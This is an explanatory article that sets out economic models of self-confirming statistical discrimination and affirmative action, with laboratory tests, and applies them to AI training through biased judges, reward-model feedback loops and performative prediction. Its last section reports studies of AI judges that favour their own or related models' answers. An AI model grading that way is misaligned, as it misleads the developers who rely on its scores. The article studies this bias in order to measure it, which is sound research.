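When this equation has several solutions, employers may hold different beliefs about two groups, and both beliefs will be correct. Coate and Loury prove that, under fairly general conditions, the equation has at least two solutions above zero whenever the gain from a qualified worker, or the value of the job to workers, is large enough.

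Only some of these solutions are stable. If employers revise their belief after each round to match the share of workers they found to be qualified, a solution is stable when a small error in the belief changes that share by less than the error. The belief then returns to where it was. If the share changes by more than the error, each revision moves the belief further away. An unstable solution is a tipping point, from which a small error leads to one of two very different stable outcomes.

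### From a two-point difference to a sixty-point gap

In a numerical example of the model, test scores x run from 0 to 1, with density 2x for qualified workers and 2(1 − x) for unqualified ones. The employer's gain from a correct choice equals its loss from a wrong one, and the better job is worth 1 to a worker.

With equal gains and losses, the employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. By Bayes' rule, this means that q × x must be at least (1 − q) × (1 − x), which simplifies to x ≥ 1 − q, so the standard s is 1 − q. An unqualified worker scores below s with probability 2s − s², and a qualified worker with probability s². The difference is 2s(1 − s), so the benefit of investing is 2q(1 − q).

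In both groups, 10% of workers can become qualified at no cost. Another 60% have costs spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.40, and for the remaining 30% the cost is prohibitive. The groups differ only in that employers initially believe 25% of group A and 23% of group B are qualified.

| Round | Benefit of investing, group A | Share that qualifies, group A | Benefit of investing, group B | Share that qualifies, group B |
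|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 40% | 0.354 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.480 | 70% | 0.256 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.420 | 70% | 0.180 | 10% |

The initial difference of 2 percentage points grows to 60 after two rounds and stays there. A qualified worker's chance of getting the better job rises from 44% to 91% in group A and falls from 41% to 19% in group B. Employers are never prejudiced, and they correct their beliefs after every round. These corrections widen the gap because employers learn from the first results that they were too pessimistic about group A and too optimistic about group B.

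The tipping point lies where the belief and the resulting share are equal:

q = 0.1 + 12 × (2q(1 − q) − 0.35)

The number 12 comes from dividing the share of workers with intermediate costs, 60%, by the width of their cost range, 0.05. The relevant solution is about 23.7%, which lies between the two starting beliefs. Near this solution, each round multiplies a belief's distance from it by more than 12. At 10% and 70%, a small error in the belief changes nothing, because no worker's cost is close enough to the benefit for the error to change their decision.

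Where the starting beliefs lie matters more than how far apart they are. If employers began with a belief of 30% for one group and 60% for the other, both groups would end up at 70%, even though the initial gap would be fifteen times as large.

The outcome also depends on how costs are distributed. In the example, 60% of all workers have costs within a narrow range, so a slight change in the benefit changes many workers' decisions at once. If costs instead ranged evenly from 0 to 1, the share that qualifies would equal the benefit, 2q(1 − q). Group A would go from 25% to 38%, 47% and then 50%, and group B from 23% to 35%, 46% and then 50%, so the initial difference would disappear within a few rounds. A gap can therefore last only if, around some belief, a change in the belief causes a larger change in the share of workers who qualify.

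Coate and Loury show that workers and employers would both be better off if employers held a higher self-confirming belief, because more workers would get the better job and employers would choose from a more qualified pool. But an employer who understood this could not bring about the change alone. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's lower standard has almost no effect on their decisions. An employer or outside observer comparing the two groups might also conclude that one was naturally less able, and evidence on productivity alone would not contradict this.

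### Quotas, subsidies and patronizing

Coate and Loury built the model to study affirmative action, which they represented as a rule that employers must give the better job to the same proportion of both groups. The rule can work as its supporters hope. Employers lower the standard for the disadvantaged group, more of its members invest, employers' beliefs about the group improve, and the rule eventually becomes unnecessary. But the benefit of investing is greatest at a particular standard, and lowering the standard below that point weakens the incentive to invest.

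Coate and Loury show this with an example in which the test has only three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose a qualified worker passes 40% of the time, an unqualified worker fails 80% of the time, and both otherwise get an unclear result. The job is worth 1, costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an employer loses three times as much from a bad choice as it gains from a good one.

If employers accept unclear results as well as clear passes from one group, a qualified worker from that group always gets the better job and an unqualified one gets it 20% of the time. Investing is worth 0.8, so 80% invest, which is enough to justify accepting unclear results. If employers accept only clear passes from the other group, investing is worth 0.4 and 40% invest, which is too few to justify accepting unclear results. The better job goes to 84% of the first group and 16% of the second.

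Now the quota requires employers to hire 84% of each group. With these numbers, if the majority makes up more than about 81% of the workforce, employers find it cheaper to hire more workers from the disadvantaged group than to turn away workers from the majority. Accepting everyone in the disadvantaged group with an unclear result raises its hiring rate only to 52%, so employers must also accept two-thirds of those who failed. Investing then protects a worker only against the remaining risk of rejection, and its value falls from 0.4 to 0.27. Only 27% of the group now invests, so employers have to accept even more of those who fail. The process settles when 20% of the group invests and three-quarters of those who fail are hired.

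Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The groups hold the better job at equal rates, but the share of qualified workers in the disadvantaged group has halved, so employers are right to think it less qualified than before. If the government removed the quota, employers would go back to accepting only clear passes. The equal outcome, in which 80% of each group is qualified, is also self-confirming under the quota, but it is unstable.

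Coate and Loury also derive conditions under which a quota must eliminate the stereotype. Roughly, this happens if the test reveals little about investment, or if the average worker would not find investing worthwhile even under the strongest incentives. A quota can also backfire if the groups actually face different investment costs, perhaps because of unequal schooling. In that case, even a modest quota widens the skill gap when the standards for both groups are already below the level that most encourages investment.

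Payments to workers avoid much of this trouble. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 1, suppose the share of group B that qualifies has settled at 10%. If the government paid members of group B enough to double the job's value to them, the share would rise to 22% and then to 70%, and it would stay at 70% after the payment ended. Suppose the government instead pays employers 0.5 for each member of group B they put in the better job, where the gain and the loss were originally 1 each. The share rises to 40% and then to 70%, but employers then set the standard so low that investing is hardly worthwhile, and the share drops back to 10%. Coate and Loury also conclude that rewarding workers for success is usually a more reliable way to break a stereotype than rewarding employers for hiring them. The exception is a group that employers never put in the better job, because its members have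 no chance of earning the reward.

### Laboratory tests

In real labour markets, researchers can rarely observe employers' beliefs or separate them from dislike, so several teams have tested the models with paid volunteers. In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) had participants play workers in Coate and Loury's model while a computer made the employers' decisions. The experiment reproduced most features of the favourable outcome, in which a quota removes the stereotype. It did not reproduce the patronizing equilibrium, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. In an earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) attributed this to a certainty effect, a tendency to value a guaranteed result more than the odds justify. In the patronizing equilibrium, workers who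 invest are guaranteed the better job, while those who don't invest usually get it.

*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) tested more conditions, with 90 students in Melbourne. In each round, participants saw a randomly drawn investment cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to invest. The better job paid 150 points and the other paid 50. The instructions described an "investment game" with no mention of discrimination or quotas, so participants noticed only that their chances of getting the better job had changed. The table shows how often they invested, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

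| Predicted effect of the quota | Before the quota | During the quota | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the stereotype | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| Raises investment, but not to equality | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| Lowers investment | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Participants invested more than the theory predicted in every condition, by between 8 and 35 percentage points. The theory was better at predicting whether investment would rise or fall. Where it predicted that a quota would discourage investment, the investment rate fell from 59% to 46%, which supports the mechanism behind patronizing. In the middle condition, however, average investment fell during the quota, although the theory predicted a rise. Feltovich and colleagues also did not find the sharp cut-off that the theory requires, a cost above which people stop investing. A computer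 played the employers and kept their standards fixed before the quota, so the experiment tests how workers respond to a standard, not whether a stereotype can sustain itself between people.

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) had 268 participants play either firms or workers, and each worker was permanently green or purple. In every round, a worker decided whether to invest while a randomly matched firm, which saw only the worker's colour and no test result, decided whether to hire. Both players did well if the worker invested and the firm hired, and somewhat less well if neither happened. When costs were equal for both colours, a worker did best to invest only if they thought the firm was at least two-thirds likely to hire, and the same threshold applied to a firm judging whether the worker would invest.

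For the first ten rounds, purple workers faced such high costs that they were always better off not investing. The researchers then equalised the costs for ten rounds. Next they paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and for the last ten rounds they removed it. The subsidy was moderate for ten rounds in some sessions, very high for ten rounds in others, and moderate for twenty rounds in the rest. The table shows the share of green and purple workers that firms hired.

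| Stage | Moderate subsidy, green / purple | High subsidy, green / purple | Long subsidy, green / purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher costs for purple workers | 91% / 14% | 90% / 17% | 84% / 10% |
| Equal costs | 89% / 52% | 90% / 54% | 83% / 63% |
| Subsidy | 73% / 70% | 72% / 86% | 69% / 85% |
| Subsidy removed | 72% / 42% | 78% / 52% | 71% / 63% |

The initial disadvantage persisted after the costs became equal. Firms still hired purple workers much less often, and in most sessions purple workers invested less. But purple workers chose to invest in between 50% and 75% of their decisions at this stage, whereas a fully self-confirming stereotype would have kept that figure near zero.

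The subsidy closed or reversed the hiring gap, but the gap returned when the subsidy ended. Firms' stated beliefs, which had changed little during the subsidy, help to explain why. Dianat and colleagues calculate that without the payment, firms acting on those beliefs would have hired purple workers in only 42% of encounters under the moderate subsidy and 47% under the high one, compared with 67% under the long one. The gap was also smallest after the long subsidy, but those sessions had started with less discrimination, so the longer duration may not fully explain either result.

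Beliefs probably changed more slowly because participants saw average hiring and investment rates from all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers had good reason not to invest. The game can't test for patronizing, because a purple worker who was certain of a job had the strongest possible reason to invest, whereas in Coate and Loury's model such a worker has no reason to.

### Why discrimination lasts and how it starts

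Aigner and Cain doubted that mistaken beliefs could explain lasting discrimination. An employer who underrates a group will lose good workers to competitors who judge it correctly, and should eventually be driven out of business. This objection is much weaker when the belief is self-confirming, because an employer who thinks that 10% of group B are qualified, and finds that 10% are, has no mistake to correct. Competition might still help if some employers held different beliefs and workers could seek them out. Coate and Loury leave this possibility open, because in their model all employers hold the same beliefs and meet workers at random.

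The models explain less well how such beliefs begin. Fang and Moro observe that most of them are not designed to explain which group ends up at a disadvantage. The groups are assumed to be identical, so the equations would work equally well if the labels were swapped, and economists usually attribute the outcome to history. Dianat and colleagues had to create that history by giving purple workers a real disadvantage at the start. In the numerical example, the difference between 25% and 23% also comes from outside the model. It could reflect past exclusion, a small difference in schooling that has since disappeared, or an unrepresentative first batch of applicants.

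Coate and Loury's groups also have no effect on each other unless a quota connects them. If group B moved from 10% to 70%, group A would lose nothing. Andrea Moro and Peter Norman (2004) changed this by assuming that firms need workers in both kinds of job and that wages depend on how many they have of each. When more members of one group train for the skilled job, the other group's reward for training falls. The groups can then specialise in different jobs even if a single group would have only one possible outcome. In that case the disadvantaged group can't escape just by adopting the other group's behaviour, because that would change wages, and the advantaged group may lose from the change.

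## Applying the discrimination models to AI training

The parts of the economic models correspond roughly to parts of a training process. In Coate and Loury's model, workers who expect little credit for a skill don't acquire it, so the employer's low opinion of them becomes accurate. In AI training, a judge's scores influence how much practice a language model gets at each kind of answer, though the language model doesn't choose what to study.

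| Labour market | AI training |
|---|---|
| Group of workers | Kind of answer, such as a style, a method or the output of one source model |
| Investment in skill | Practice that training gives the model at that kind |
| Share of the group that is qualified | Share of the model's answers of that kind that are good |
| Employer's belief about the group | What a judge has learned about that kind, updated when developers refit it |
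| Getting the better job | Passing the judge's selection or earning a high score |

Suppose a model can solve geometry problems with algebra or with a diagram, and the judge slightly underrates diagrams. The model then uses diagrams less often, so it gets less practice with them and its diagram solutions become worse than its algebraic ones. If developers refit the judge on the new answers, it learns that solutions with diagrams tend to be worse, which is now true.

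### Level bias and sensitivity bias

A judge can treat two kinds of answers unequally in two ways. A level bias, like the reward gap b, raises the scores of one kind regardless of quality. A sensitivity bias, like the less accurate test in Phelps's model, makes the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones within one kind.

The table shows two judges that either pass or fail each answer. Half of the answers of each kind are good.

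| Judge and kind of answer | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Difference | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level bias, kind A | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 65% |
| Level bias, kind B | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 45% |
| Sensitivity bias, kind A | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 50% |
| Sensitivity bias, kind B | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |

A developer who compared pass rates would notice the level bias but not the sensitivity bias. Yet the difference between the first two columns of figures determines how much a model can learn from the verdicts. In Coate and Loury's model, the same difference determines how much a worker benefits from investing.

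In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how this difference affects training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, bad answers become rarer if the difference is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, training has no systematic effect. They found the same reversal when they trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards.

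If a judge's pass rates for good and bad answers differ by 50 percentage points instead of 100, training takes roughly twice as many steps. The delay grows as the model improves. By the team's formula, a model trained with a judge that passes 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones learns half as fast as it would with a perfect judge when half of its answers are bad, but only about a quarter as fast when 5% are.

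Rad and colleagues don't consider judges whose errors differ between kinds of answer, so applying their theory to sensitivity bias is an inference. The theory suggests that the bias would delay improvement in the affected kind without preventing it. But training may end before that kind catches up, and the kinds may compete in the meantime. If 80% of A's answers and 60% of B's have become good, the sensitivity-biased judge in the table passes 74% of A's and 54% of B's, although it favored neither kind at the start.

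A reward model can also rank answers of one kind correctly but give them nearly identical scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across the initial policy's answers, so a more accurate reward model is not always a better teacher. To find a sensitivity bias, a developer would need to compare the spread of scores within each kind of answer as well as the judge's accuracy.

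*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. On average, the models were 4 percentage points less accurate on African American Language, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. A gap of this size would have only a modest direct effect on the speed of learning. For instance, if accuracy on pairs fell from 80% to 76%, the surplus of right over wrong verdicts would shrink from 60 percentage points to 52, or by about an eighth.

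### A toy model of bias and practice

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers, not evidence about any real system. A model solves one type of problem with method A or method B, and each starts with a share of 50%. In every round, the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's, rise by

0.02 + 0.2 × (share of A − share of B)

The 0.02 is a constant level bias, equivalent to preferring A by 50.5 to 49.5 when two answers are equally good. The other term represents practice, since the more common method improves faster and the judge rewards the improvement.

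| Round | Share of A, bias only | Share of A, bias and practice | Share of A, bias and practice, with the bias removed after round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| 20 | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 30 | 65% | 94% | 92% |
| 40 | 69% | 99% | 99% |

Practice makes little difference for the first ten rounds, because the shares are still close. By round 20, practice adds more than four times as much per round as the bias does. Removing the bias at that point has little effect, because A is now the better method and even an unbiased judge will favour it. Without the practice term, A's share would have stayed at 60% once the bias was gone.

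The bias decides the outcome only because the methods start out equal. With the bias, the tipping point is a 45% share for A, where B's advantage from practice exactly cancels the judge's preference. If A started at 40%, B would take over despite the bias.

The result also depends on whether anything pulls the model back toward equal shares. Suppose training reduces the log-odds by a fixed percentage each round, as a KL penalty might. With a 20% reduction, A's share settles at about 55%, compared with 52% without practice. With a 5% reduction, it settles at about 99%, compared with 60% without practice. When the shares are nearly equal, practice adds about 10% of the current log-odds per round, so it can make a small lead keep growing only if the reduction is smaller than that.

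### Selection and practice in real training

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied separately how a small language model learns to choose a method and how it gets better at using one. They taught the model arithmetic with scrambled number symbols. Half of the problems were easier to solve by working forward from the starting number, and half by working backward from the result. The model learned both methods but at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised its accuracy from 47% to 96%. The model learned which method to choose within about 40 steps and kept getting better at using the methods long after that.

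This improvement required harder problems. When the team trained the model on problems no longer than those it had already seen, it got better only at choosing a method. A model may therefore show no practice effect when it has little left to learn from its tasks. Improvement also didn't spread between types of problem. A model that knew only the backward method went from 39% to 96% on problems suited to that method and stayed at 12% on the rest.

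The model kept using both methods, however. When 90% of the problems favoured working forward, about 90% of the model's solutions worked forward. The toy model can't produce this result because it has only one type of problem.

*Echo Chamber* (2025), by contrast, found that models that had learned several answer formats before reinforcement learning quickly converged on one and suppressed the others. The theory of Rad and colleagues similarly predicts that, among equally correct methods for a single prompt, the one most common at the start eventually displaces the rest, even if the checker makes no mistakes. One approach therefore seems more likely to take over among interchangeable ways of answering the same prompt than among methods that suit different prompts. The arithmetic experiment based rewards on checking the final answer, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be with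 a biased AI judge.

### Evaluators that learn from their own decisions

No published model appears to put an AI judge in the place of Coate and Loury's employer. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), on language models' preference for text written by language models, comes closest and cites Becker as well as Coate and Loury. But machine learning researchers have studied similar loops in lending, hiring and image labelling.

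Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse predictions that change what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their simplest example is a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is

0.5 + μ + εθ

where the forecast is 0.5 + θ, μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If the forecaster keeps refitting θ to the latest results, it settles at μ/(1 − ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the forecast rises from 60% to about 64% and is then correct. The feedback has multiplied the original bias by 1.43. The toy model with a 20% reduction works in the same way. Practice there feeds back half of any lead, which doubles the log-odds at which A settles.

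Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β measures how quickly that function's slope can change. Under these assumptions, refitting has a single stable point, so two groups with the same data and responses would reach the same point. The lasting gaps between identical groups in Coate and Loury's model require the data to respond more strongly. Large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature assumption, so the theorem can't guarantee that a refitted judge will converge.

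A forecast may be stable, meaning that refitting no longer changes it, and still be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily far from the best achievable result. So a judge that matches all the latest data could still have led the model to a worse outcome than another judge would have.

An evaluator may also stop collecting the data that would correct its mistake. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that share information about the workers they hire but learn nothing about those they reject. Majority and minority workers are equally skilled, but firms must learn separately how to judge skill from each group's characteristics. If a few early minority hires happen to perform poorly, the whole group can look less able, and firms then stop hiring from it and never discover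 their error.

If each round brings one candidate from each group, the error corrects itself, because the majority candidate is sometimes so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate. But the error can last indefinitely if a single minority candidate competes with more than log₂ N majority candidates, where N is the number of firms that hire in turn. For a thousand firms, that threshold is about ten. A reward model could have the same problem if developers refit it only on best-of-n winners and one kind of answer rarely wins. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing hires from the group that firms know less about until the firms have enough data.

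A group can also gain an advantage from being observed more, even when the ratings are fair. In Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, buyers who favour one group's top-rated sellers trade with them more often and so expose more of the bad ones. This makes a top rating more reliable in that group, which justifies the extra attention. Under some conditions, a small shift in attention is enough to tip an equal market into this state.

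Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a simpler process without a judge or any investment, in which a model labels some of the data that will train its successor. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always gives the likelier label will call everyone a nurse, while one that picks labels at random in the original proportions will preserve the ratio. If each model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, they prove that

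total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

where m is the number of new human-labelled examples per round and k the number of model-labelled ones. If models label 80% of the new data, the bound is 5δ.

The bias grew by very different amounts across the experiments. In one, 50% of the images showed dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. In another, 70% of the people in certain categories of photographs were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Most of the increase from 70% to 97% came from training the first model, before any feedback.

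With text, the amount of amplification depended on how the model generated it. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. The larger increase exceeded the bound. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the lack of any guarantee that a model used in this second way reproduces the proportions in its data. Selection by an AI judge is meant to change those proportions, so the more stable results from sampling offer limited reassurance about such selection.

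### One standard for different kinds

A single scoring rule can favor one group over another even if neither is easier to assess. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to assessments based on many features. In each round, the institution refits its rule to its current applicants. If one rule can perfectly identify the qualified members of every group, the only stable outcome in which anyone invests is the best one for everybody.

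Lasting inequality can arise when each group has its own perfect rule but the institution must use the same rule for both. In one version, each rule is a direction in feature space. If the two directions are 45 degrees apart, adopting the first group's rule halves the second group's benefit from investing. A compromise halfway between the rules would give both groups three-quarters of the full benefit, but it is unstable. Once one group has slightly more qualified members, the institution does better by moving to that group's rule, and the other group then invests less. This happens when the institution gains more from accepting a qualified applicant than it loses from accepting an unqualified one. When the loss is larger, the rule can swing back and forth between the groups indefinitely.

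Using a separate decision rule for each group solves the problem if each rule can be perfect. Liu and colleagues show that if the rules can't be perfect, separate rules can keep a group that starts with few qualified members at that low level. Subsidising the cost of investment raised the disadvantaged group's level of qualification in both situations. For AI judges, the equivalents would be a separate rubric for each kind of answer and extra training on the neglected kind.

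A separate rubric differs from marking down a kind of answer for its past results. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) considers a court that wants to deter crime. The court's verdicts would be more accurate if it took a group's crime rate into account, but individuals can't change that rate, so using it weakens their incentive to obey the law. In the basic model, the court deters crime best by requiring equally strong evidence to convict members of every group. This result can fail if the evidence is less reliable for one group. By analogy, a judge used for training should score the answer itself and ignore the past results of that kind of answer, even if they would help to predict quality.

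Developers could also guarantee each kind some practice for a limited time. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) models a rule that makes employers hire equal proportions of each group into entry-level jobs but leaves later hiring unrestricted. In the model, good results improve a group's reputation, which makes it easier for the group's next generation to invest. The groups converge on a stable, equal outcome, and the rule eventually has no effect. Workers compete within their own group for a limited number of places, so they still have a reason to invest, unlike in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium.

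The equivalent in AI training would be to keep the best few answers of each kind for several rounds. But Hu and Chen assume that the groups have equal underlying ability, whereas some methods of answering really are worse than others. Giving every method equal practice would then use computing time on some that the model should abandon.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Workers in the economic models invest because they expect rewards, whereas in ordinary training an AI model changes in response to scores its answers have already received. A promise of fairer treatment can therefore change workers' behavior immediately, but an AI model must first produce the neglected kind of answer and be rewarded for it.

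The patronizing effect can still occur despite this difference, because a judge that passes every answer of one kind, good or bad, provides no signal for improving those answers. The sudden jump in the numerical example of Coate and Loury's model is harder to carry over. It happens when many workers with similar costs change their decisions at once, and nothing in ordinary training obviously corresponds to that. Practice could still produce a tipping point more gradually, as in the toy model.

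A self-confirming belief in the full sense also requires a judge that learns from the results, such as a regularly refitted reward model or a model that grades its own answers. Refitting can also correct a mistaken belief if the new data include enough answers of the underrated kind. Many judges, such as prompted judges with fixed instructions and reward models that developers never refit, apply the same standard in every round. The toy model shows that practice can still turn the bias of such a judge into a real difference in skill.

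Different groups of workers are made up of different people, but one network produces every kind of answer, so practice at one kind may improve the others. If half of the benefit in the toy model carried over, A's share would reach 66% after 20 rounds instead of 75%. If all of it did, the share would be 60%, the same as without practice. The arithmetic experiment found little such transfer, but its two types of problem were artificial, and skills such as clear writing probably carry over more easily. The kinds of answer also compete for a fixed total probability on each prompt. This competition is closer to Moro and Norman's model, in which one group's gain can be the other's loss, than to Coate and Loury's, in which the groups are separate.

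Developers also have much more control than Coate and Loury's employers, none of whom can change a group's incentives alone. A developer usually controls all the rewards in a training run. It can copy the model, give both methods equal practice in the copy and compare the results, which would show whether the weaker method is inherently worse or has only had less practice. Testing the judge on the current model's answers would not show this, because after 20 rounds of the toy model, method A's answers really are better. To run the comparison, the developer must have thought to treat the two methods as separate kinds and still have a model that can produce both.

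## Measurements of AI judges favouring their own output

Developers often have a model grade its own answers, as with DeepSeek-V4, or those of a closely related model. The risk is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, above equally good outputs from others. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weaker model's may be right. A study therefore needs an independent standard of quality.

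### Separating bias from good judgement

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's answers to the same questions, and an answer key shows which answer in each pair is better.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is better | 54 (justified) | 6 | 60 |
| Own answer is worse | 16 (unjustified) | 24 | 40 |
| All comparisons | 70 | 30 | 100 |

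The raw rate of self-preference is 70%, but 54 of those 70 choices were correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as the rate at which the judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which that answer is better. Here the bias is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points, which is also the 16 unjustified choices minus the 6 cases where the judge rejected its own better answer. Because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out, a judge that made 16 of each would have a bias of zero, so Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on the unjustified choices.

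### The self-recognition hypothesis

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model was then given one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. In separate tests, it judged which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

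The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to recognise their own summaries. With examples from 500 articles, both models passed 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it favoured them, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line.

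The experiment had no independent measure of which summary was better. Panickssery and colleagues point to indirect evidence of bias. When two models judged the same pairs, each often preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have strengthened the correlation between recognition and preference. The judgements were also unreliable. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the summaries were swapped, and Llama 2 in 89%. The paper describes its results as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

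### Comparing judges with people and with each other

One solution is to have people rate the same answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained annotators rate each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then acted as judges. In simplified form, the team fitted this equation:

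judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + same-family bonus

The leniency term accounts for some judges scoring everything higher than others do, and the slope accounts for judges responding more or less strongly than people to differences in quality. The own-answer bonus is the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another answer that people rate equally.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a positive bonus. Two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were around 0.02, which is enough to decide which of two strong models ranks higher, since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The equation assumes that people and judges otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge favours a certain style more than people do, and also writes in that style, that preference will look like a bonus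 for authorship.

Researchers can also hold quality constant by giving the same answer to several judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) used this method with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The answers from a judge's own family came from a related model, never from the judge itself. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the team compared how each judge treated its own family and the others, Qwen seemed to have a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi none. When they compared how the four judges treated the same family's answers, the estimate for both was 7.6 points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points, and adding quality labels from human annotators did not reduce the effect.

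Averaged over the families, judges gave their own family's answers 55% of the support, where 50% would be neutral. This is about the same as the 55–45 preference for bullet points in the earlier example, or a reward gap of 0.2. In the idealised retraining loop with large K, such a preference would raise a feature from 10% of outputs to 50% in 11 rounds. A family's style of answer could spread this way only if the judge chose among answers from several families. Awuni and colleagues distinguish their result from preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data the judge generated.

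In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of judges in medicine, using more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Part of this gap arises because judges that move their own answers up also push the others down. If all eight favour themselves equally, each moves its own answer up by about 1.07 positions. The effect was roughly half as large in simulated consultations with patients. No doctors rated the answers, so quality was judged only by the other models.

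Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much more variation. They tested 20 models on 100 prompts, using only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given nearly the same average score. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how often it picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

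Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and the average difference across all 20 was less than 2 percentage points.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their baseline includes each pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one, so a preference for long answers cancels out within the baseline, which reflects only how consistently the judge decides. A model that both writes and prefers long answers would therefore still appear to favour itself, while one that writes shorter answers than it prefers would appear to favour others.

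### Controlling for difficult questions

Even with a perfect answer key, unjustified choices may have causes other than favouritism. They occur only when the judge's own answer was worse. This often happens because the question was hard for the judge, which may then be bad at judging any answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's answer with a worse answer from another model and repeated the comparison. In the table above, the judge picked its own worse answer in 16 of 40 cases. If it also picked other models' worse answers in 14 of 40, authorship would explain only 2 of the 16.

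The team repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and half of the individual experiments lost statistical significance. The effect reversed in the summarisation task from Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than inferior summaries from other models. This reversal is less certain than the overall result because it is based on fewer than 200 summaries for each model and dataset, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior.

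Some results also differ widely from the overall average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answer over a right one about 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers.

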